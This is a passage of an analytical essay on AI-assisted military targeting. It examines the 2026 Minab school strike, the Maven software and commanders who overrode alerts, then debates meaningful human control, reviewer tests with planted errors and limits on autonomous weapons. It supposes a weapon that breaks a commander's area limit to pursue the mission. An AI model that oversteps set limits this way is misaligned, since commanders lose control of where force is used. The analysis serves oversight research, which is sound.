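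Rank also affects these decisions. A lieutenant who refuses a target may have to defend the refusal to a colonel who wants the target struck, whereas a cadet who disagrees with a robot in a classroom risks nothing. The lieutenant might therefore approve a doubtful target without trusting the software, and someone looking only at the log could mistake obedience for automation bias.

Most of the experiments also tested people alone, while an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may all review a real nomination. If each independently catches half of the wrong targets, only one wrong target in eight gets through. If the lawyer and the commander assume that the analyst has already checked, half get through. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments, which could show whether extra reviewers examine the evidence or rely on one another.

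The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was unrealistic too, because it was wrong about half the time. An officer might use good software for weeks without seeing a mistake, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that such an officer would be less alert when one came. The participants also committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. An officer who sees the box around the truck first has no earlier answer to defend, and may follow a wrong label more often than the participants did.

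## The Minab school strike, step by step

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city of 80,000 people. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that no American targeting error this century has killed more children. People reviewed the target at several stages, and no published account suggests that software ordered the strike. The New Indian Express (2026), retelling Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence that the target was military stayed high throughout.

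### The dead

The missiles struck during morning lessons. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first impact and called their parents to collect them. The second strike hit that room. Just Security counts three impacts, while Bloomberg's sources and UN investigators count two missiles.

Death tolls differ too. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 156 dead: 120 of the school's 403 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran counts 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to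 strike* cites Iranian state media for a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Other sources give 168 as the total number of people killed. The UN human rights chief did so in March, in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). Iran's Press TV gave the same total in November and said 123 of the dead were children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The state media figure may therefore come from someone mistaking the total for the number of children.

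### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Military Times notes that the school had a website, and Albergotti reports that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

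An American intelligence analyst noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also by Bloomberg, reports that the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a tool with no link to the official database for developing targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input, and the Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

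The analyst did what an active reviewer should do, using satellite images and without the time pressure of war. But the analyst's remark never reached the commanders, and someone who can neither correct a target record nor stop a strike is not a human arbiter. The later reviewers may have had even better evidence, since the walls and markings were still there.

### Warnings that commanders overrode

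According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unchecked. That is a sensible way to keep track of where targets are, because launchers move, but it is less suitable for finding out what a building is used for.

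The Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts on records that needed rechecking. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved strikes, including the one on the school, despite these alerts, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news outlet that summarised CNN's report, a senior officer had to approve such a site before it could go on the strike list.

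The alert about old data was reason enough to ask for a recent image, or to leave the building off the first day's list until someone had one, even though a commander could not have learned from the alert that the building was a school. The approval rule gave the decision to a person with the authority to refuse, and if CNN's sources are right, that person used the authority to save time.

Commanders can also order "target vetting", in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. American doctrine makes this optional, though one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but its findings on this building are not public. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) expressed concern that the school was on lists of "verified"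 targets.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack, and The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve the targets.

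In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. With Maven they did much of that work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. They entered the school's site with its old military label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they took the absence of a flag to mean the record was sound, they made an error of omission. It is also unclear whether the people using Maven could see the alerts that CNN describes.

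Reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti's sources said. If something looks wrong, they can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel. A reviewer with only an outdated image would have had little reason to ask. The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using images that nobody had updated in seven years, but those would date from about 2019, when the fence, the pitch and the play markings were already there. If the images were sharp enough, a careful reviewer could have questioned the label without new intelligence.

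Staff could also have searched public sources. At ten minutes per target, looking up 1,000 targets in online maps and business listings would have taken about 167 hours, or three eight-hour days for seven people. Checking whether a school is publicly listed at a given location would not have replaced a full update, but it is a much smaller task. When American intelligence staff began revising several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, the work took more than a year.

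Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have done that search. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their teams, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve it in planning. Such reviews, which include mapping where civilians are and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike, had become routine but were not mandatory.

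A review might or might not have exposed the error, but someone looking for civilians has more reason to search for a school than someone filling a list of naval targets. Even a reviewer who could not identify the building could have suggested hitting it at night, when the classrooms would have been empty, though this would have meant giving up surprise at one fixed site.

### People, software or both

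The main accounts draw on different evidence and emphasise different failures.

| Account | Basis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | People kept an outdated target list and missed public information |
| Aydogan, July | CNN's sources | Commanders overrode alerts about old intelligence |
| Los Angeles Times, September | Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry | Old data, rushed planning, overreliance on AI and staff cuts |
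| UN mission, September | Its own investigation | US forces knew of a substantial risk and failed to verify the target |

Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can search far more information than human analysts. The sources seem to be right about where the error began, since people had left the wrong label in the database. But people may have been less likely to ask for an image comparison because they believed Maven was already checking, so AI may have helped the mistake go uncorrected without having caused it.

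Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir may well be right about its legal duties. The armed forces would then have to explain why they let staff plan strikes without making sure those staff knew what the software checked.

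Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions, and this may well be true of Minab. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led the same command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision there. Nothing made public contradicts either of them. People could have approved the target at every stage, each relying on a label that nobody had checked against the building.

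### The UN mission's finding

Human Rights Watch pointed out soon after the strike that the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had broken this rule and committed a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered the failure worse than negligence because US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

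The mission also concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building. That rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door, and makes the wrong label central to the case. The finding is not legally binding. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department gave it no credibility and that the White House accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense".

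The alerts reported by CNN support the charge of recklessness, because a commander who overrides a warning about old data knows that the site may have changed. The alerts are weaker evidence that anyone knew a school might be there. It would help to know whether the alert on this building looked different from hundreds of others, and whether the officer who approved the strike had seen any image of the building.

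The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account does not mention this and traces the strike to an old record of a naval facility. In early reporting, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said the building was on the list as a factory and another who said there was an arms depot in the area. If planners believed a commander was inside, they needed recent information about who was in the building, which an old database entry could not have supplied.

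### What remains unpublished

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Cooper ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the work had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the findings were still undisclosed.

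The kill chain ends with a damage assessment, and within a week its first two stages indicated that US forces had hit the school. Cohen reports that as of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant images and intelligence. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Cohen's sources said Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from their interviews, so commanders still bombing Iran could not use it to avoid repeating the mistake.

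About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The House and Senate have each drafted provisions that would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. Cooper told Congress in May that the school's destruction "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

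Families sued for compensation in Tehran in late November. Iran's government says it has also started proceedings in the United States and four European countries. A father named Zarei, who searched morgues and hospitals for four days before finding his son Ali, told EFE that he wanted to know how and why a country with the best satellites and missiles had attacked the school. The unpublished report may explain much of this.

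### Changes at Central Command

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

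Such a check could well have caught the error at Minab, given how much public evidence there was of a school. But nobody has published figures on how many wrong targets it misses. Staff who trusted Maven to find outdated data when it had no such function may trust it even more now. Maven also cannot correct the official database, so any error it finds will remain there until a person changes the entry.

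Better software does not stop commanders from overriding alerts. If they are again ordered to strike 1,000 targets in a day, they may override the new alerts as they reportedly overrode the old ones. Central Command has since restored a handful of the civilian-harm posts it cut, according to Straight Arrow News, and in October it held a symposium on preventing civilian harm. None of the published changes would require commanders to look at a current image before overriding an alert.

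## What an active human decision-maker needs

At Minab, an analyst had evidence of the school and commanders had the authority to stop the strike, but a human decision-maker needs both the evidence and the authority. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and military researchers have tried to work out what else such a person needs, mostly under the name "meaningful human control".

### Control over each attack

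UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. The group's managing partner, Richard Moyes, later developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff in a briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The briefing starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not meaningfully in control.

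They list four elements of control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must act while that information is still current, and someone or something must be able to intervene in time. People must be accountable for what they start. A loitering munition that recognises launchers reliably may meet the first requirement. Its commander still lacks control without being told that the harvest has begun and the district is full of tractors pulling long trailers, which the munition could mistake for launchers.

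Control in this sense runs from design and training to the inquiry after a strike. But Roff and Moyes insist that a person must also apply legal judgement to each attack, because the law requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. A general who approves a campaign cannot make that judgement for every attack within it, and a weapon must not start another attack without a new human order.

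The law does not fix the size of an "attack", which can involve several uses of force against several targets. If an army treated a week of bombing across a district as one attack, a single approval would cover all of it. Roff and Moyes want the requirement for human control to prevent attacks from being defined this broadly. It can do so only if states agree on the maximum area and duration of an attack, which Roff and Moyes do not specify.

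### Tracking

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis. They borrow from a theory of free will in which people control an action if they would have acted differently given a strong reason. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail this test, since he stays indoors even when he sees that someone outside needs his help. They apply the test to people and machines working together, and derive two conditions from it.

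The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose the commander would hold fire if there were children in the farmyard. The system tracks that reason if it would detect children and call off the strike when they are there, and would report no children when there are none.

A system can have a good record while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It performed very well by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Targeting software could similarly learn to recognise launchers by the deep ruts that heavy vehicles leave. It might work well until harvest time, then mistake farmers' harvesters for launchers because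 they leave similar ruts.

A system can also follow an order exactly while missing its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later refinement of the theory that separates immediate intentions from the wider reasons behind them. A commander might want the launcher destroyed only to protect a convoy. Software that destroys the launcher after the convoy has passed follows the commander's intention but not the reason behind it.

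Tracking does not require the reasons to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and is guilty because of that control.

### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's action lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who cannot recall a missile may be responsible because they decided to launch it.

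The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know that their software confuses pipes with launchers but expect commanders to catch the mistakes. The commander knows that she will have to answer for the strike but thinks the software is more accurate than it is. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody has both kinds of understanding. Something similar may have happened at Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records while Palantir regarded data quality as the government's responsibility.

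Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who use such a system must check in advance whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A pilot should find out before take-off when the collision-avoidance system permits an override. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves targets should find out before the shift whether the screen gives access to the original video. If it doesn't, the officer should object then, because it will be too late once 200 nominations are waiting.

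### A ban in disguise

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects that strict versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". If a person must directly control every individual attack, no weapon may select and attack targets on its own. That would outlaw anti-missile systems that navies and tank crews already use and few people oppose. Some campaigners have openly sought a ban. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful control.

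Wood also disputes the tracking condition, using the example of an office thermostat. Its owner sets it to keep the room at 72 °F. One day a colleague visits whose illness makes a cool room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for more heat, but Wood argues that the owner still controls it and is at fault for forgetting to adjust it. In the same way, Wood argues, a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it negligently.

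The example shows that control and good conduct are different things. It is less convincing as a model for weapons, because the owner can normally turn the dial at any time. If the dial were locked from morning to evening and a cold room could kill a visitor, setting it at breakfast would look like a poor form of control. How closely a weapon resembles an ordinary thermostat depends on how much can change between launch and impact. Very little changes in 90 seconds over open sea, but a great deal can change in six hours over a farming district. A rule that someone must approve every shot is therefore too strict for a ship's gun, but reasonable for a strike on a farmhouse that an officer has time to examine. Wood's alternative is to rely on limits that people set before launch.

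### When software only recommends

Wood's objection has less force against decision-support systems, because a person already approves each target and a stricter standard would not forbid any weapon. Amoroso and colleagues propose such a standard by adapting what the ICRC said about autonomous weapons in 2021. Decision-makers must be able to check whether what the software reports is true, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, estimate what a strike would do, and filter the software's advice. They want states to put this standard into a treaty or, failing that, into their military manuals. But it would rule out some rates of attack, since nobody can do all of this in 20 seconds.

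*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, sets out six dimensions of control developed by a NATO team: freedom to choose between courses of action, power to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree. The paper uses the term "nominal human control" for a person who is there to satisfy a policy but has little or no influence. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit written with 49 specialists, similarly defines human agency as the capacity to foresee a system's effects, decide in time, and act in a way that makes a difference.

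These lists mostly describe what a person must be able to do. But an officer with enough knowledge, time and power may still approve everything if refusing damages careers, or if the strike goes ahead unless someone objects. So a workable standard has to cover the organisation as well as the officer.

### Seven practical conditions

An officer needs enough time to examine each case, since otherwise approval does not reflect a judgement about the target. When there are 1,000 targets a day to review, giving each one more time requires more officers or fewer strikes. Logs can record how long a file was on the screen, but not whether the officer was examining it. A better check is to give officers test cases with two, ten and thirty minutes for each, and find the point at which extra time no longer helps them catch more mistakes. The army can then use that point as the minimum review time.

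Some of the information must come from outside the system, because extra time achieves little if the officer spends it looking at the same label. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information they have and neglect what is missing. Outside information might be a fresh drone pass, a public map or a call to someone who knows the village. Gathering it takes aircraft and analysts, and a second source may turn out to be a copy of the first. Auditors could check for this by tracing each piece of evidence in a sample of approved files to its origin. In the case of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, they would have found that several approvals relied on the same wrong location.

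Officers must also know how the software fails. They need its error rate in this terrain and season, and pictures of the things it confuses. This gives the commanders who bear the responsibility the knowledge of weaknesses that programmers already have. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism", partly to counter marketing that promises superhuman accuracy. The training takes time, and the list of weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy, so armies will be tempted to restrict it. Trainers can test officers by showing them new images and asking them to predict where the software will go wrong.

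Officers also need legal competence, because they can get every fact right and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example by treating any casualty estimate below the cut-off value as proportionate. The army must either train the reviewers or give them quick access to a lawyer, and military lawyers are scarce. A written exam can establish whether officers know the rules, but testing whether they can apply them requires pairs of files that differ in one legally important fact, such as whether the surviving crew member is reaching for a rifle or lying unconscious. An officer who orders a second strike in both cases has not applied the rule on fighters who are hors de combat. Because experts disagree so widely about proportionality, examiners should be slow to mark a particular number of deaths as the right answer, but they can fairly ask whether the officer noticed and weighed the family in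 the farmhouse.

None of this helps an officer who is afraid of being blamed for a refusal. Protecting officers from that blame means some lawful targets will escape and a few officers may refuse out of laziness. A superior could still overrule a refusal, but only after examining the file and signing for the strike. An army can check whether this protection works by comparing the promotions of officers who refuse often with those of officers who rarely do. If a unit has 10,000 approvals and no refusals, its officers aren't really reviewing the targets unless its software is perfect.

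If nobody makes a decision, the default should be "no strike", so that nobody is killed because a connection dropped, a timer expired or an officer was exhausted. This default lets lawful targets escape when communications fail, and it is wrong for a ship under missile attack. Engineers can easily test it by leaving the screen unattended in a trial and seeing whether the weapon fires. They should also count the clicks each choice takes, because the easier choice is the default in practice, even if the manual specifies the other.

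Finally, the officer should state the reasons for each approval in a few sentences. An entry such as "Launch tube visible in two drone passes; nobody seen at the farmhouse since yesterday evening" gives investigators and relatives something to question, but "Score 0.94" is not enough. Writing the reasons takes a few minutes, and under pressure officers will paste the same text into every file or have a language model compose it. Auditors can look for repeated wording. They can also check that the reasons are about that particular target by giving them to a colleague who has not seen the case, along with five files, and asking which file they belong to.

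An army could make some of these checks before it buys a system. International law already requires states to review new weapons, and Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes using those reviews to find out whether meaningful human control is possible. A review before purchase can establish that the screen shows the original video, but not that officers will still watch it when they are tired and weeks into a war.

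### A test with planted errors

To find out whether officers really examine targets, an army has to give them some that it knows to be wrong. Real nominations are of little use for this, because often nobody learns whether the target was lawful. Testers can build false nominations from sites they know well, such as a farm with a load of pipe or a depot that has become a clinic, and mix them with sound ones. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

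Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. One reviewer approves all 1,000, while another examines each file and refuses 30 of the wrong nominations and 45 correct ones.

| | Approves everything | Examines each file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations refused (of 100) | 0 | 30 |
| Sound nominations refused (of 900) | 0 | 45 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 900 | 885 |
| Wrongful strikes | 100 | 70 |

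The first reviewer does no work but makes more correct decisions, 900 against the second reviewer's 885 (30 + 855). An army that ranked its officers by accuracy would therefore reward the passive one. Looking only at refusals would be worse still, because 45 of the second reviewer's 75 refusals were mistaken. A superior could cite that as evidence of poor judgement, even though the other 30 refusals prevented wrongful strikes.

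Accuracy is a misleading measure because it treats a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad. The second reviewer prevents 30 wrongful strikes but misses 45 sound targets, and so does better if a wrongful strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target. A commander who considers it nine times as bad would easily choose the second reviewer. If refused targets are only sent back for another look, and 30 of the 45 sound ones return in time, the second reviewer does better as long as a wrongful strike is more than half as bad as a missed target.

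Researchers who study civilian uses of AI already count the two kinds of error separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure reliance, treats reliance on AI as appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about sales listings, records four outcomes: following correct advice, overriding correct advice, following incorrect advice and overriding incorrect advice.

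An army could summarise these outcomes in a single score by taking the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer refuses and subtracting the share of sound ones refused. The second reviewer refuses 30 per cent of the wrong nominations and 5 per cent of the sound ones, and so scores 25 points. A reviewer who approves everything or refuses everything scores zero, and one who refuses at random scores about zero. The score therefore measures how well a reviewer tells wrong nominations from sound ones, but commanders still have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

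During the test, the system must make it impossible to fire at a planted target, even after a reviewer approves it. The file must contain, or give access to, evidence of the error, because otherwise reviewers could find it only by luck. The test also needs many planted errors, since a reviewer who catches 30 per cent in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 9 to 21 out of 50. Reviewers who know that one nomination in ten is false will probably be more alert than they would be with software that is nearly always right. This makes the test a less accurate measure of their usual performance, but it also helps to keep them alert, because reviewers who regularly find planted errors do not learn that checking is pointless.

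Planted errors work best for testing factual judgement, because testers know the right answer. The paired files that test legal competence can also test moral judgement. Testers give half the officers a file in which a farmhouse is empty, and the other half the same file except that a family is asleep in the farmhouse. If both groups approve the strike equally often and give the same reasons, the family's presence made no difference to the decision. This experiment tests whether the officers and the software together meet the tracking condition.

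### Four ways to arrange the review

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), the experiment on planning healthy meals, is the best evidence that the order and pace of a review matter. It tested having people decide before seeing the advice, ask for it, or wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the advice did. They helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others. However, people tended to trust and like a system less under the conditions in which they performed better with it. An army that chose its screens based on officers' preferences could therefore end up with the least protective one.

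Judging before seeing the recommendation also shows how much the machine changed the person's decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement with an AI does not show whether someone relied on it or reached the same view independently. The AI's influence can be measured by recording a first judgement, showing the advice, and then recording a final decision, as the experimenters did in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). An auditor can then ask why an officer changed "farm vehicle, load unclear" to "launcher" after seeing a score.

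The drawback is that people may cling to their first answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their initial judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. An officer who at first mistakes pipe for a launcher may therefore dismiss a correct warning. Officers also cannot search the whole district first, so the software still selects the picture, and its selection is itself a hint. Testers could weaken the hint by mixing in pictures of ordinary trucks that the software did not nominate, much as police place a suspect among other people in a line-up.

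Two independent reviewers would catch more mistakes than one, but they would also block more lawful strikes. Suppose each refuses 30 per cent of wrong nominations and 5 per cent of sound ones, and either can block a strike. Together they stop 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of the wrong nominations and 1 − 0.95² = about 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of the same 1,000 nominations, the second reviewer prevents 21 more wrongful strikes and blocks about 43 more lawful ones. Leaving aside the cost of the extra officer, adding the second reviewer is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is at least about twice as bad as a missed target. If both had to object to stop a strike, they would prevent only nine wrongful strikes, compared with 30 for one reviewer alone.

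These figures assume that the reviewers do not influence each other or make the same mistakes. There appears to be no published experiment on two people checking an AI's targets, and the record of successive reviews at Minab and Belgrade is discouraging. At a minimum, the second reviewer should not see the first one's decision and should have some evidence that the first did not. For instance, one could work from the drone video and the other from maps and public records.

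Deliberate delay is simpler to build. Amoroso and colleagues recommend systems that slow down at the points where people make the gravest decisions. A screen might keep the approve button inactive for ten minutes, or until the officer has opened the latest image. The second version is better because an officer can wait ten minutes without learning anything. Either delay could let a launcher escape while its crew prepare to fire, so commanders would need a way to shorten it. Judging by the overridden alerts at Minab, commanders would probably do so too often unless they had to give a written reason each time.

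The fourth design is software that presents objections to the officer's decisions. After an approval, it might display the question, "Has anyone checked whether this truck was here during last year's harvest?" The evidence for such prompts comes mostly from medicine and other civilian work. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that conversation with an AI can lead to more appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation, but can also increase overreliance when the AI is wrong.

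The content of the challenge matters, because officers would soon click past an "Are you sure?" box that appeared after every decision. A challenger that used the same data and model as the targeting software would probably share its mistakes, and one that questioned only refusals would push officers towards approving strikes. A challenger could also lead an officer to reverse a correct refusal, so testers should plant errors in its challenges as well.

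Armies can test these designs against each other. Kahn and colleagues note how little behavioural research exists on automation bias in military settings, but the US Air Force already brings staff and software companies together to measure how fast they can plan. The organisers of such an exercise could randomly assign officers to one of the four designs or to an ordinary approval screen, give them all the same nominations, including planted errors, and publish how many wrong and sound targets each group refused.

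## Control exercised before the attack

Planted errors and slower screens improve the review done shortly before a strike. Some writers think people should instead exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they design a system, write the rules of engagement and choose where to use it, and then let the system act within those decisions.

### Santoro's case against the last-minute override

Santoro argues for control before the attack in the Modern War Institute essay that contains the white-van example. In traffic management, a human overseer can work as a backstop because mistakes are visible, people can revisit decisions and delay does little harm. In combat, the overseer may have only seconds, knows no more than the software, can process less of the data and often cannot undo the result. Santoro concludes that last-minute override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, which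 is when most people especially want it.

Santoro would therefore have the army, rather than each operator under fire, set the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians. The army could set different thresholds for different places, such as a probability of 0.9 in open country and 0.99 near houses, as long as people chose both figures in advance.

Operators would still watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing. This can work well if the signs appear before a strike. If software normally finds five launchers a day in a district and one morning finds 60, a supervisor can stop it without examining any of the 60.

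A gradual decline is harder to catch. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of its strikes, and a change of season raises that to 15 per cent. A supervisor gets reliable reports on 20 strikes and raises an alarm if three or more were wrong. There is only about a 60 per cent chance that the supervisor will raise the alarm, and if so, at least three wrongful strikes will already have happened. If the error rate had stayed at 5 per cent, there would still be a false alarm about 8 per cent of the time.

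Santoro also treats high stakes and short deadlines as if they always occur together. A strike on a suspected depot can kill dozens of people even when there is a week to review it beforehand. Good design does not remove the need for judgement later. Before Minab, the Pentagon's software had a sensible safeguard that flagged old records, and commanders reportedly overrode its alerts.

### From control to command

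If people make most of their decisions in advance, "control" may be the wrong word for what they do. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would sign the control directive before sending out a machine that will act too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow. It would state the permitted missions, terrain and weather, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions.

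The commander would prepare in simulations with lawyers and engineers. These would run slower than real time for a system that reacts in an instant, and faster for one that spends weeks crossing an ocean. Like a patient's consent, the commander's signature would count only if the commander had the relevant facts. For example, a commander who had heard only about the successful trials would not really have authorised what the weapon does in fog.

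Devitt warns that care directives often fail, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. She suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since engineers can restrict what they do. But an army faces an enemy who will try to create situations the directive does not cover. And unlike a patient, who signs for their own treatment, a commander signs for what will happen to other people.

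In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose replacing the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They base the idea on mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which commanders give subordinates a purpose, limits and a desired result, and let them choose the method. They argue that constant control depends on radio links an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines worth having.

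Hepworth and colleagues imagine a driverless vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves it once it is under way. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show.

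That is reasonable for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient, but the same behaviour in a weapon would defeat the purpose of setting a limit. Suppose a commander permits attacks within five kilometres of a road to protect a convoy, and the weapon loses its communications link just as a launcher drives out of that area. If the weapon is programmed to put the commander's purpose above the stated limit, it will follow the launcher, perhaps into a village the commander had deliberately left out. Some limits therefore have to hold even when breaking them would serve the mission.

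### Limits that hold after launch

Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have drafted a list of such limits. The December 2025 version, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), covers the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. It also bars a system from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement, and calls for a way to deactivate it in time or a mechanism for it to disable itself.

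A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from a fault nobody has noticed, since a weapon that may attack twice cannot make 50 mistakes. Limits on area and duration keep the commander's information from going out of date. If the nearest people are a distance *d* from the target and travel at speed *v*, a check that the place is empty stays good for about

*t* = *d* / *v*.

In open country, where the nearest village is 3 kilometres from the target, someone walking from the village at 5 kilometres an hour would reach the target in 36 minutes. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would take three minutes. In a town where people live 50 metres from the target, someone can walk there in 36 seconds.

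Limiting the types of target a weapon may strike helps with distinction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) favours targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. This limit does little for proportionality, because a tank is still a permitted target when it is parked beside a school.

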